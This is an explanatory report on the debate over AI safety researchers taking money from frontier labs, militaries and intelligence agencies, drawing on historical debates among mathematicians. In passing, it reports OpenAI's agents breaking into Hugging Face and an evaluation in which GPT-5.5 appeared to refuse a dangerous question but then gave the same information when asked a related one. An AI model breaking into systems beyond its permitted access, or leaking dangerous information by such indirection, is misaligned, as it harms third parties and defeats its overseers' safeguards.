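# Should AI safety researchers accept funding from militaries, intelligence agencies or frontier labs?

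## Who pays for AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and the testing of models for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone make a weapon or evading human control. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ many of these researchers and fund others. The best-known labs are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Defence and intelligence agencies also fund some of the work. Both kinds of funder have a stake in the research, and people in the field disagree about whether to accept their support. Older disciplines have had the same argument. American mathematicians argued about defence money in the 1980s, and cryptographers about the influence of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts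 foreign communications and protects American ones.

Safety researchers work in several kinds of institution. The large labs have their own safety teams, who can study models before release. University groups mostly work on models that anyone can use. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI run their own research programmes. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test labs' models or review their safety claims. Some governments have set up institutes. A leading example is the UK AI Security Institute, a civilian body that has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These roles overlap. Redwood is mainly a research group, but Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI brought it in as an outside investigator in 2026, after OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging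 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The field is small, with somewhat more than a thousand full-time workers in 2025, roughly half of them in technical research.

### Where the money comes from

The labs' spending on their own safety staff is probably among the largest items, but it is one of the hardest to measure because the labs do not publish annual safety budgets. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a lab should divide its computing power, collects some of the few figures available. Anthropic said safety took up about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Neither figure includes salaries, and the two are not comparable. Anthropic's measures actual use, while OpenAI's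 is a promise based on a fixed stock of computing power, so it shrinks as a share of the total whenever the company buys more chips.

It is also hard, as Gan notes, to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and legitimate safety work can be both. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. Any total for lab spending on safety would depend on whether such work was counted.

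Outsiders have tried counting publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 Google DeepMind papers, which a language model sorted by title into safety, capabilities and other. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. These counts are weak evidence about funding because a short post counts as much as a year's project. Anthropic's share may also have fallen only because its product teams began to publish more, a possibility mentioned in the analysis.

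Philanthropy is much easier to trace. The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

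The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled from public information in mid-2026, has estimates for the other large donors. Many of the figures are best guesses, and those for 2026 are projections.

| Source of money | What it is | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Largest philanthropic funder | $351m | over $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $350m |
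| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that controls OpenAI | none | $250m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| Alignment Project | Fund led by the UK AI Security Institute | £27m in its first round, over both years | |
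| Frontier labs' own research | Salaries and computing power | no reliable total | no reliable total |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Grants and contracts | no reliable total | no reliable total |

Including smaller donors, the bulletin's rows total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are somewhat too high because donors also give through one another, so the same dollar can appear in two rows. The bulletin also lists Coefficient Giving at $400 million for 2025, probably because it defines AI safety differently. Adding up what recipients report would not help. For example, FAR.AI had more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but its principal supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all already in the table.

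The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a pledge of $25 billion to causes that include technical work on "AI resilience". Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported a pledge of $1 billion over the following year, also for all causes. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists AI model safety as one of four areas within its resilience programme, so safety researchers could receive a small part of either pledge.

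More private money may follow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan described this projection as conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, which Anthropic has now done. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Such donors may not be fully independent of the labs that made them rich. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for detecting loss of control over AI from public information, recommends treating company money that arrives through intermediary foundations as cautiously as direct industry funding.

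Civilian governments give less than the large donors do. The best-documented government programme is the Alignment Project. The UK government announced the project's first 60 grants in February 2026, to projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million fund, about a fifth. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. A researcher with one of these grants therefore has government, lab and charity money. The government promised a second round in February, but the institute has closed applications and considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It has also awarded seed grants worth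 up to £4 million in total for protecting wider society from AI risks.

Labs' gifts to outside researchers are small compared with these sums, as far as anyone can trace them. Leading developers and charities set up the AI Safety Fund together in late 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts it at just over $10 million.

No estimate of how much defence and intelligence agencies spend on AI safety research is very reliable. DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the US defence department and intelligence services, have both paid for work on making AI systems reliable and hard to tamper with. But they tend to file it under headings such as assurance, robustness or trustworthiness, alongside work meant only to improve weapons or sensors. The United States also publishes the total size of its intelligence budget but keeps the breakdown secret,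 so even someone who added up the unclassified programmes would not know what fraction of the agencies' safety spending they covered.

All the known sums are small next to what investors put into AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving's $168 million for that year was half of one per cent of that. Researchers who turn down lab or agency money can ask other donors, who are giving far more than in 2024. But one organisation accounts for more than half of the philanthropic total, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* points out that the big donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time.

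### What form the money takes

The form of support determines who has a say over the work. The arrangements below are typical, but individual agreements give funders more or less say than these.

| Form of support | Who chooses the topic | Who holds data and results | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient |
| Grant | Recipient, within the funder's call for proposals | Recipient | Recipient, sometimes after showing the funder a draft |
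| Contract | Funder | Whoever the contract names, often the funder | Often subject to the funder's review |
| Salary | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Equity | Gives the company no formal say | Gives the company no formal say | Gives the company no formal say |
| In-kind support | Recipient, within the terms of use | Usually the recipient, though the provider may see how the recipient uses its system | Depends on the access agreement |

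An unrestricted gift pays for an organisation and lets it decide what to do. The donor gets no rights, but a recipient that hopes for a second gift has reason to keep the donor happy. A grant pays for a project that the researcher has proposed. The funder influences the project mostly before it starts, by writing the call for proposals and choosing among applicants, and can continue to give advice afterwards. The Alignment Project's grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute's alignment team offers to help recipients shape their projects.

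Under a contract, a funder pays for a specified piece of work, so prepublication review appears most often in contracts. This review gives a funder or agency the right to see work before publication, and sometimes to delay or cut it. Written terms can also protect researchers' independence. When OpenAI committed $2 million in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children, the participating teams kept control of their conclusions and remained free to publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

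Salaries give the funder the most control, since an employer can reassign a researcher or decline to release a paper without breaking any promise. Lab employees often hold shares as well, which give the company no control over their research but tie their wealth to its reputation, even after they leave for a university or an evaluation organization.

In-kind support means help other than money, such as computing power, free use of a model or access to unreleased models. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training and adapting models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants were for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a company withdraws an offer like this, a researcher can buy computing power elsewhere, but only the lab that built an unreleased model can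 grant access to it. An evaluator that takes no money from a lab may therefore still depend on the lab's goodwill to do its job.

Several contributors can also pool their money in a fund and have a body that none of them controls distribute it. The Alignment Project comes close to this, although the institute that leads it is also a contributor.

### How money can matter

A researcher has a conflict of interest when their income or standing depends on a party with a stake in the result. This does not imply misconduct. An evaluator whose main client is the lab it is testing has a conflict of interest even if every report it writes is scrupulous. A conflict may do no harm, but when it does, the harm can take three forms.

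Sponsorship bias is the tendency of funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder, and it can occur without anyone lying. Suppose a tester has to decide whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen. The tester chooses the tasks, how many attempts the model gets, how hard to try to get round its refusals, and what score counts as dangerous. Reasonable people could disagree about each choice, but if the tester makes every one slightly in the funder's favour, a model that would have been reported as dangerous can be reported as safe. Researchers usually look for sponsorship bias by comparing funded and unfunded studies of the same question.

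Funders can also have an agenda effect, which means that their choices about what to pay for change which questions researchers study. If labs pay for work on making models refuse dangerous requests, and nobody pays for work on whether to build those models more slowly, every published paper may be correct and the field will still be lopsided. Finding this imbalance requires looking at what the whole field studies and leaves out, because checking individual papers would not reveal it.

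Finally, money can buy silence and implied endorsement. A researcher may keep quiet about a funder's conduct because a contract requires it or because the next grant is uncertain. A company or agency that supports respected scientists also looks more responsible, whatever those scientists find. Silence is the hardest of these effects to study because it leaves little evidence apart from contracts and the testimony of people who later decide to talk.

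A safeguard against one of these harms may not prevent another. The terms of OpenAI's child safety network protect the teams' conclusions, but the company might not have offered the same money for research on a subject it found less welcome.

### Labs and agencies

Labs fund safety research whose results may count against them. If an evaluator finds that a model deceives its users, or an alignment researcher shows that a training method fails, the lab may face delay, expense or regulation. So the main worry about lab money is that it will influence what researchers conclude and what they leave unsaid. Their work also helps the lab directly by making its products more dependable, which critics who think the labs are moving too fast see as a drawback.

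A defence or intelligence agency usually pays for research that it may use or keep secret. It may have no preference about whether a particular alignment method works, and would often rather know the truth than hear good news, since its own people will rely on the system. A researcher who fully trusts the results may still object to how the agency uses them. A technique that makes an AI system follow orders reliably will also do so in a weapon or a surveillance programme, and an agency that learns of a serious flaw may prefer to exploit it rather than have it fixed.

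Lab funding and military or intelligence funding differ in degree. Labs keep findings secret for commercial reasons, and some sell to armed forces, so a researcher employed by a lab may be contributing to military systems without signing a defence contract. An agency that has bought an AI system, or staked its reputation on one, has much the same reason as a lab to dislike a report that the system is unsafe.

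## What are the arguments for taking the money and for refusing it?

Most arguments on both sides predict what will happen if a researcher accepts or refuses the money, so evidence can count for or against them. Others concern what a person is willing to be part of. Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist, has refused military money since the late 1970s because he does not want his life's work to contribute to war. He turns down even harmless grants, so proof that a particular grant had done no damage would not change his position.

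### Reasons to refuse

Someone who depends on a funder has something to lose by criticising it, and people tend to avoid such losses, often without noticing. A field that depends on money from labs or agencies will therefore under-report what those funders do wrong, and researchers who want to speak freely should not depend on that money. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, applies this to the frontier labs, which aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ellen thinks that working long hours at a for-profit company, among colleagues on the same payroll, impairs a person's judgement about safety. Defence money can create the same dependence. Barnes, in *A Transversable Path*, a letter to the magazine *The Scientist* from about 1989, recalled overseeing university contracts for the US defence department and being "appalled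 at the power I wielded as a mere junior officer".

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, has described this kind of self-deception in himself. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers he trained and others who built on his work, he admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his research was safe. But he wanted to protect work he loved, and a researcher at a university or charity can have the same motive, so giving up a lab salary removes only one reason for silence.

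The best reply is that people who take the money do speak out. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, senior colleagues who stayed endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a highly critical paper on defence funding, acknowledges that the military partly supported one author's other work. These cases show that money does not silence everyone, but they cannot show how many people kept quiet. A well-known researcher whom several labs would like to hire also has less to fear than a student on a one-year grant.

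Critics also argue that anyone who thinks a company or agency is on the wrong course should not lend it their good name, because this helps it look responsible. Ellen calls this "safety-washing" and says that looking serious about safety makes it easier for labs to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. A commenter on Ellen's post asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that lists lab jobs, lends its own good reputation to the labs. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist who built machines controlled by living rat neurons, had the same objection to defence money. He told The Village Voice, in *Make Robots Not War* (2003), that he did not want the military to get any credit for his achievements.

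Eminent researchers lend a funder more legitimacy than unknown ones. A well-known professor may lend a good deal, but can take some of it back by criticising the funder in public. An unknown student lends almost none, and nobody will notice if the student refuses the money, for the same reason. Kuipers seems to have understood this. He accepts that some military-funded research is virtuous but refuses all of it because, as he told Trinity News, "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful", and he has lectured on his reasons.

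A third objection is that the work will help the funder do harm. Potter kept on his bulletin board a dilemma adapted from the philosopher John Passmore. Scientists who take money from a body such as the US Office of Naval Research are cheating if they know their work will be useless to it, and must take responsibility for the outcome if they know it will be useful. A scientist who wants neither to cheat nor to answer for the use of a weapon therefore has to decline the money.

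Kuipers came to his position through experience. During a postdoctoral year on DARPA money, he found that the main interest in his research on cognitive maps, the mental models people use to find their way around, came from agencies that wanted smarter cruise missiles. He later saw colleagues drift into military work they had never planned to do, and he described the process to the Village Voice. The first project is entirely innocent. When the grant is up for renewal and the researcher has students to support, the programme officer asks for the same research with a military example in the proposal. At the next renewal, there is little money for pure research but some for an application the military needs. The researcher then visits commanders to persuade them that the invention will help in the field. No single step seems worth refusing, and after a decade or two the researcher thinks their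 younger self was naive. If Kuipers is right, researchers will find it easiest to refuse before they have taken a first grant.

Widder and colleagues found signs of this pressure in the defence department's own documents. They searched 7,187 files from its calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. A 2024 fellowship call, for example, invited "blue sky" research with no specific application, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs and to help train students for the defence workforce. Widder and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a pattern and did not measure how common it was. Calls also show what an agency hopes for, which may differ from what researchers do. Researchers may include the expected sentence about soldiers and then study what they had always meant to study. Similarly, Rohde (2026), in *What happens when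 universities partner with weapons labs?*, predicts that a computing facility shared by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory will draw staff and students towards questions about nuclear weapons. The mathematician William Thurston in the 1980s and the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway in 2015 also worried about what defence money was doing to their own disciplines.

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who accepted a US Air Force grant, has the best answer to this objection. In *Why I took military funding*, Bryson (2016) recalls a colleague asking her how she could do work that might affect where a bomb fell. Bryson replied that she published all her code, had no idea who used it and might already be affecting who got bombed. The colleague said angrily that this was why she studied the evolution of language, which nobody could use for good or ill. Bryson's proposal to the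 Air Force, however, drew on her own research into the evolution of language. Refusing a grant does not stop militaries from using published work, as Potter also accepted, but it does keep the researcher from tailoring the work to military needs. The objection is therefore strongest where funders steer the research.

The last objection applies mainly to frontier labs. Safety work that makes a lab's models easier to sell helps pay for more capable ones, which nobody yet knows how to control, so a safety researcher at a lab may bring the danger closer. Critics often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots into a product. Ellen adds that managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work, and that research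 into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Bengio argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He does not expect adequate regulation in time and asks researchers who put safety first to leave. His nonprofit, LawZero, wants to recruit them.

80,000 Hours disagrees, because it considers the line between safety and capabilities research very fuzzy and thinks that much of the work that makes models more useful probably does not make them more dangerous. Ellen reasonably asked what that claim was based on, but the opposite claim needs evidence too. The objection also applies to research that labs don't fund. If a university group uses a charitable grant to develop an alignment method and publishes it, any lab can build the method into its next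 model. Refusing a lab's salary avoids only the extra speed-up from working directly on its products and unreleased models.

### Reasons to accept

The simplest argument for accepting the money is that some worthwhile work has no other funder. Steven Aftergood, a policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Village Voice that only the defence department would fund many areas of technology and that most people could not afford to rule out a whole agency. The physicist Peter Zimmerman opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, yet advised friends to take its money and "do some useful physics with it instead of seeing it wasted". His advice directly answers Passmore's dilemma, because spending a harmful programme's budget on something useless to it may be a public service. But the advice works only if the programme's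 managers fail to notice, and a scientist who follows it has to mislead them or hope that they do not ask.

Some evidence suggests that other funders do not automatically replace lost military funding. The Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* quotes at length a study of American universities, fields and scientists after 1970, when defence support for research shrank sharply. Publications and PhD training fell in the places that had relied on it most. Kuipers experienced a similar loss when he gave up cognitive maps and moved to AI in medicine. The Canadian group Science for Peace replies that if society values a project such as a vaccine, governments should move the money from the military budget to a civilian agency. That is sensible advice for a government but of little use to a researcher whose funding is about to run out. For AI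 safety, the argument for taking the money is weaker than it was in 2024 because philanthropic funding has grown so much since then.

Access is harder to replace than money, and researchers cannot study some safety questions without a lab's unreleased models or its computing power. Even Bengio concedes that lab employees have "vastly more information and resources than the public" to bring about change. But outside evaluators get some access by agreement, without taking a salary, and much alignment research needs only models that anyone can download. Bengio's alternative is to build separate institutions, and he reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in October 2026. The argument from access therefore best supports taking lab money for work that needs a lab's private models, and is much weaker for theoretical work.

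Defenders of lab and defence jobs also hope to change decisions from within. An engineer writing for EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, changed their mind and now wants more conscientious graduates in the defence industry, where they could question the use of drones and press for limits on the weapons they help design. A commenter on Ellen's post made a similar case for the labs, arguing that people in an organisation come to share beliefs, so a lab with more employees who argue that AI could kill everyone will take that possibility more seriously. The commenter thought this might even favour jobs outside the safety team, because managers can easily dismiss a safety specialist's worries as part of the job.

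Critics reply that new recruits have little influence inside a lab. Labs keep their most sensitive information for senior staff. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and so has reason to wait for clear evidence, but the evidence may never be clear enough to persuade outsiders. Competition limits senior staff too. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for the evaluator METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. If he is right, even a persuasive insider can change a company only as far as competition allows. Influence from within is a better reason for a few senior people to stay than for many junior people to join.

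Another argument for taking lab money is modelled on environmental law, under which polluters often have to pay for cleaning up. Labs create the risk and profit from it, so they should bear the cost of reducing it, and if researchers refuse their money, charities and taxpayers have to pay instead. In 2026, for example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, accepted $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation for a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. When one of its staff first told colleagues about talks with OpenAI, their main response was that the company could start by not making models that help attackers. The staff member, who later defended the grant on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, thought this was fair but insufficient. Other companies were advancing just as fast, so the world would need better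 defences whatever OpenAI did.

SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models, through a separate division with its own leadership and budget. The grant gives OpenAI no formal control over what that division publishes. In April 2026, while the foundation was still considering the grant, the division published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that reported serious problems. On several benchmarks, the model seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then gave the same information by answering a closely related one. This is good evidence that a pending grant doesn't have to soften a report, though it is one episode and the account comes from the recipient. The grant's defender worries less about open pressure than about the testers slowly becoming more generous, and worries most that OpenAI could cite the grant as proof that it is doing enough. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and their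 boards are almost identical.

Polluters can be made to pay without letting them choose who does the cleaning or the inspecting. A compulsory levy on labs, or a pooled fund that no single lab controls, would satisfy the principle that polluters should pay without making any researcher depend on a lab's goodwill. Neither yet exists on the scale of the labs' own spending, so for now the principle is a better argument for changing how labs pay than for accepting a particular grant.

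The most direct defence of taking military money is that protecting a country is a legitimate public purpose and should be done well. Bryson grew up with what she calls "knee-jerk pacifist purism", but came to think that countries keep the peace partly by ensuring that an attacker would lose more than it could gain. In 2008 the Air Force invited her to study cultural variation with computer simulations of many interacting individuals. By then it was widely accepted that American planners had misjudged how Afghans and Iraqis would behave, and that many people had died as a result. Bryson thought better research might have prevented some of those mistakes. She did not accept every kind of military work, and had earlier taken a job in England largely because she was unwilling to work on battlefield robots.

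A pacifist will reject the premise that military defence is valuable, and evidence about funding will not resolve that disagreement. Others can accept the premise and still object to a particular programme, because defence can be valuable in general even when a given war or weapon is unjustified. Preventing mistakes can also have mixed effects. A test that stops a military AI system from confusing civilians with soldiers saves lives each time the system would have failed, but it may also lead commanders to use the system more often.

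### Who would do the work instead?

The effect of a refusal often depends on who would take the researcher's place. In an early online post, *How to Decrease the Chances of Total Destruction*, Heliotis (1983) urged computer scientists to refuse military research money. A reader objected the same day that someone else would take the money, read the refuser's publications and carry on from there. The commenter on Ellen's post argued similarly that if a safety-minded person turns down a lab job, the lab will hire someone less skilled and less worried about safety.

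This argument weakens the case for accepting as well as the case for refusing. If someone else would do the work, most of the good and most of the harm will happen anyway. Suppose a lab is certain to fill a safety post. Its first-choice candidate would do 10 units of good a year there, or 5 at an independent nonprofit. The runner-up would do 9 at the lab or 3 elsewhere. Whoever takes the post also does 4 units of harm by helping the lab sell its models and improve its reputation.

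Now suppose the lab offers to fund a project that only the first researcher could run. The good and the harm are the same as before, but neither happens if the researcher refuses. The runner-up works elsewhere either way.

| | Good at the lab | Good elsewhere | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the lab will fill anyway: researcher accepts | 10 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Post the lab will fill anyway: researcher refuses | 9 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
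| Project only this researcher would run: researcher accepts | 10 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Project only this researcher would run: researcher refuses | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The researcher should turn down the post and accept the project, although both do more good than harm. The post causes the same harm whether the researcher or the runner-up takes it, so the choice depends only on the good each would do. The researcher would do 1 unit more good than the runner-up at the lab but 2 units more elsewhere, so turning down the post is better. Accepting it would be better if the runner-up would do only 7 units of good at the lab. The project's harm counts in full, so accepting is right only if the project's good minus its harm exceeds the 5 units of good that the researcher could do elsewhere. Any harm above 5 units would reverse the answer.

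In practice, nobody knows these numbers, and the harm may depend on the person. If the lab's first-choice candidate is famous and brings it undeserved trust that does 2 more units of harm, accepting the post scores 7 instead of 9. Ellen's deeper objection is that treating the choice as an individual one misses what a community can do. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs, a lab might have to hire from far down its list of candidates or leave posts empty, and the public would learn that safety researchers did not endorse it. The harm would then no longer cancel out. But the lab might carry on at the same speed with fewer people who care about safety. The calculation also leaves out Kuipers's reason for refusing, which is that a willing replacement would not make his own contribution to a missile acceptable.

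### What evidence can test

Apart from such moral commitments, the arguments depend largely on five questions of fact:

- Do funded researchers reach conclusions that suit the funder, or keep quiet about its failings? If not, the objection about silence loses most of its force.
- Do funders steer researchers towards different topics, as Kuipers saw happen to his colleagues?
- When researchers refuse, does the lab or agency slow down, hire someone worse or carry on as before?
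- Do safeguards such as separate budgets and a written right to publish keep findings honest over many years and grants?
- Can researchers get enough money from funders with less of a stake in the results, and get it in time? Where they can, it is much harder to argue that the work would otherwise not be done.

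## What happened when mathematicians tried to limit defence money?

Some of the best evidence on what refusal achieves comes from mathematicians. From the 1940s onwards, a few individually turned down military work. In 1988 the members of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), the main professional body for US research mathematicians, voted on defence money, and three years later its officers reported on the results.

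Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had worked on military problems during the Second World War, was one of the first to refuse. A researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper to use in a guided missile project. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, because he thought such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He was withholding information rather than declining a grant, and he admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. He could "only protest pro forma", but he welcomed the chance to raise the moral question in public.

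In 1970 Alexander Grothendieck, one of the most influential mathematicians of the twentieth century, left the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris, where he had done his most famous work, over its funding from the French defence ministry. The ministry provided only a small share of the budget, usually put at about 5%, but that made little difference to his argument. He counted a salary from any institution that regularly received military funds as collaboration with the military.

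Grothendieck explained his position in talks that summer, published in English in Kaplansky, Jeffery and colleagues' *A Survey of Operator Algebras* (Queen's University, Ontario, 1971). The excuse he heard most often was that scientists who took military money diverted it from worse uses, much as Zimmerman later argued about SDI. Grothendieck replied that advanced countries will pay for science anyway, so taking the money through the army only increases the army's share of public spending and makes the army look respectable. When others told him that civilian grants came from the same treasury, he answered that anyone who believed this should refuse both kinds, and that anyone who could not afford to should refuse one and admit that the gesture was limited. He did not expect individual refusals to achieve much in practice until scientists organised.

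At about the same time, the US Congress passed the Mansfield amendment of 1969, which required the defence department to fund only research directly related to a military function. According to Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of a magazine that campaigned against military research, the department's research spending at universities fell by 22% in real terms between 1969 and 1970, and by 1975 it was 48% below its 1969 level. Campus protests against the Vietnam War probably contributed to the fall. President Carter's administration later read the amendment so broadly that it ruled out almost nothing, and the spending more than doubled in real terms between 1977 and 1986.

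### Thurston's case against military grants

William Thurston, a Princeton geometer and Fields medallist, wanted funds for computing so that he could stop spending his time looking after machines. People repeatedly offered him military support, but he declined it, and more than one person criticised his refusal on ethical grounds. He explained his reasons in *Military Funding in Mathematics*, a long letter he sent to the AMS's Notices in October 1986.

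He began with the rapid shift toward military funding. In 1980, federal research and development money was split about equally between civilian and military purposes. By 1985, the military share was 72%. The military share of research money alone was lower but had risen by a similar amount.

Thurston thought computer science showed where mathematics might be heading. In 1985, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, gave the top four computer science departments an average of $31,000 per faculty member, while the defence department gave them $279,000. Thurston wrote that such a department was "in effect owned by the military", which was usually wise enough not to exert much control but could do so when it wanted. The funding figures show only that the departments depended on the military. As evidence of harm, Thurston said that military funders had favoured applied work over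 theory, and that chip design researchers now exchanged information mainly at military conferences closed to outsiders. He also acknowledged that DARPA had played a crucial part in building computer science as a discipline.

*Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding* (Davis, 1987) describes a meeting in New York on dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time. DARPA had recently started a mathematics programme with a budget of $10 million, a large sum for the field. Some participants thought the meeting was a scientific workshop, but the military funders regarded it as a briefing on how researchers would spend their grants, and closed it. A few specialists without grants were shut out. The governing council of the American Mathematical Society passed a strongly worded resolution, but nobody gave up a grant in protest. DARPA later spread the money over more specialties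 and gave vague assurances about open meetings.

Thurston next argued that military money affected people who had not chosen to take it. A military grant was often large compared with a mathematics department's other income. If the department shared the money among all its graduate students, those with scruples would have to accept it or leave. If it paid only the grant holders' students, they would probably be better off than other students, and professors who refused military money would find it harder to attract students. Many of the grants also excluded foreigners. Computers bought with military money raised the same problem, because a department could either share them or let grant holders build what Thurston called "mini-empires".

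This argument is strong because it does not depend on whether military research is wrong. A professor can accept a grant with a clear conscience and still leave a student with no good alternative. University administrators can also put pressure on faculty. The biologist Jonathan King told Science for the People that most of those at a faculty meeting in MIT's biology department voted against seeking Navy money for a teaching programme. At a second meeting, he said, the chairman told them that the administration would take a refusal into account in the department's next budget, and the faculty reversed its decision. King opposed the Navy money, so this is one side's account, but it shows how a university can use a department's budget to discourage a collective refusal.

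Thurston's best-known comparison likened military research grants to an advertising budget. The federal budget for mathematics research was about one five-thousandth of the military budget, or roughly the cost of a fighter plane. Sums that small hardly mattered to the armed forces as spending, but the grants were highly visible. Glossy military brochures carried pictures generated by mathematicians' computers, and programme directors cited distinguished grant holders to justify whole programmes, even when they were free to ignore the programme's mission. James Ionson, who ran the SDI office that funded university research, had said that his office was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that a researcher at MIT was something to sell. Thurston wrote that many mathematicians would never take a fee to advertise SDI, but that a grant could amount to the same thing.

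Ionson's remark is good evidence that at least one official valued researchers for their names. But in 1988, when Charles asked him whether the government had set up his programme partly to win support for SDI in universities, he called the idea "absolute garbage" (*Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*). Both statements could be true, since an office can be founded to do research and later use its researchers' reputations to defend its budget.

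Thurston also expected grants to make scientists less willing to criticise military projects. The director of DARPA's mathematics programme had told a 1986 meeting that grant holders needed to go out and support the programme. Donald Hicks, the defence under-secretary in charge of research, went further, saying that scientists who criticised the Pentagon's policies were "free to keep their mouths shut" and that he was free not to give them money, although the department said he was speaking hypothetically. Science for the People also reported a precedent from 1968, when several mathematicians with military contracts signed an advertisement urging colleagues not to do research that contributed to the Vietnam War. The agencies that paid them wrote that they were considering ending the contracts, and one suggested that continuing might embarrass the professors. Other scientists protested and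 the military renewed the contracts. Open threats may therefore do less to silence researchers than their own private guesses about what a funder will tolerate.

### What the defenders said

Thurston reported that many of his opponents gave the excuse Grothendieck had heard most often, that a grant kept money from worse uses. He replied that the amount was too small to deprive the military of anything, and that in return the military gained mathematicians' good name and access to their ways of thinking. This reply also weakens his own side's case, because refusing such small sums would not hamper the military either. Refusal could have an effect only through the message it sent or the loss of the researchers' skills.

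Grant holders also said they were doing the same basic research they would have done for the NSF. This was sometimes true. Davis recalled that many mathematicians had spent a semester at the Army Mathematics Research Center in Wisconsin without doing any weapons-related work. Thurston thought the claim was plainly false for the field as a whole, because military agencies had to justify their spending by military needs. An official of the Army Research Office had described the mission of its mathematics programme as "shock, blast, and penetration". Thurston believed the NSF supported a far wider range of ideas on a comparable budget, though he had not measured this.

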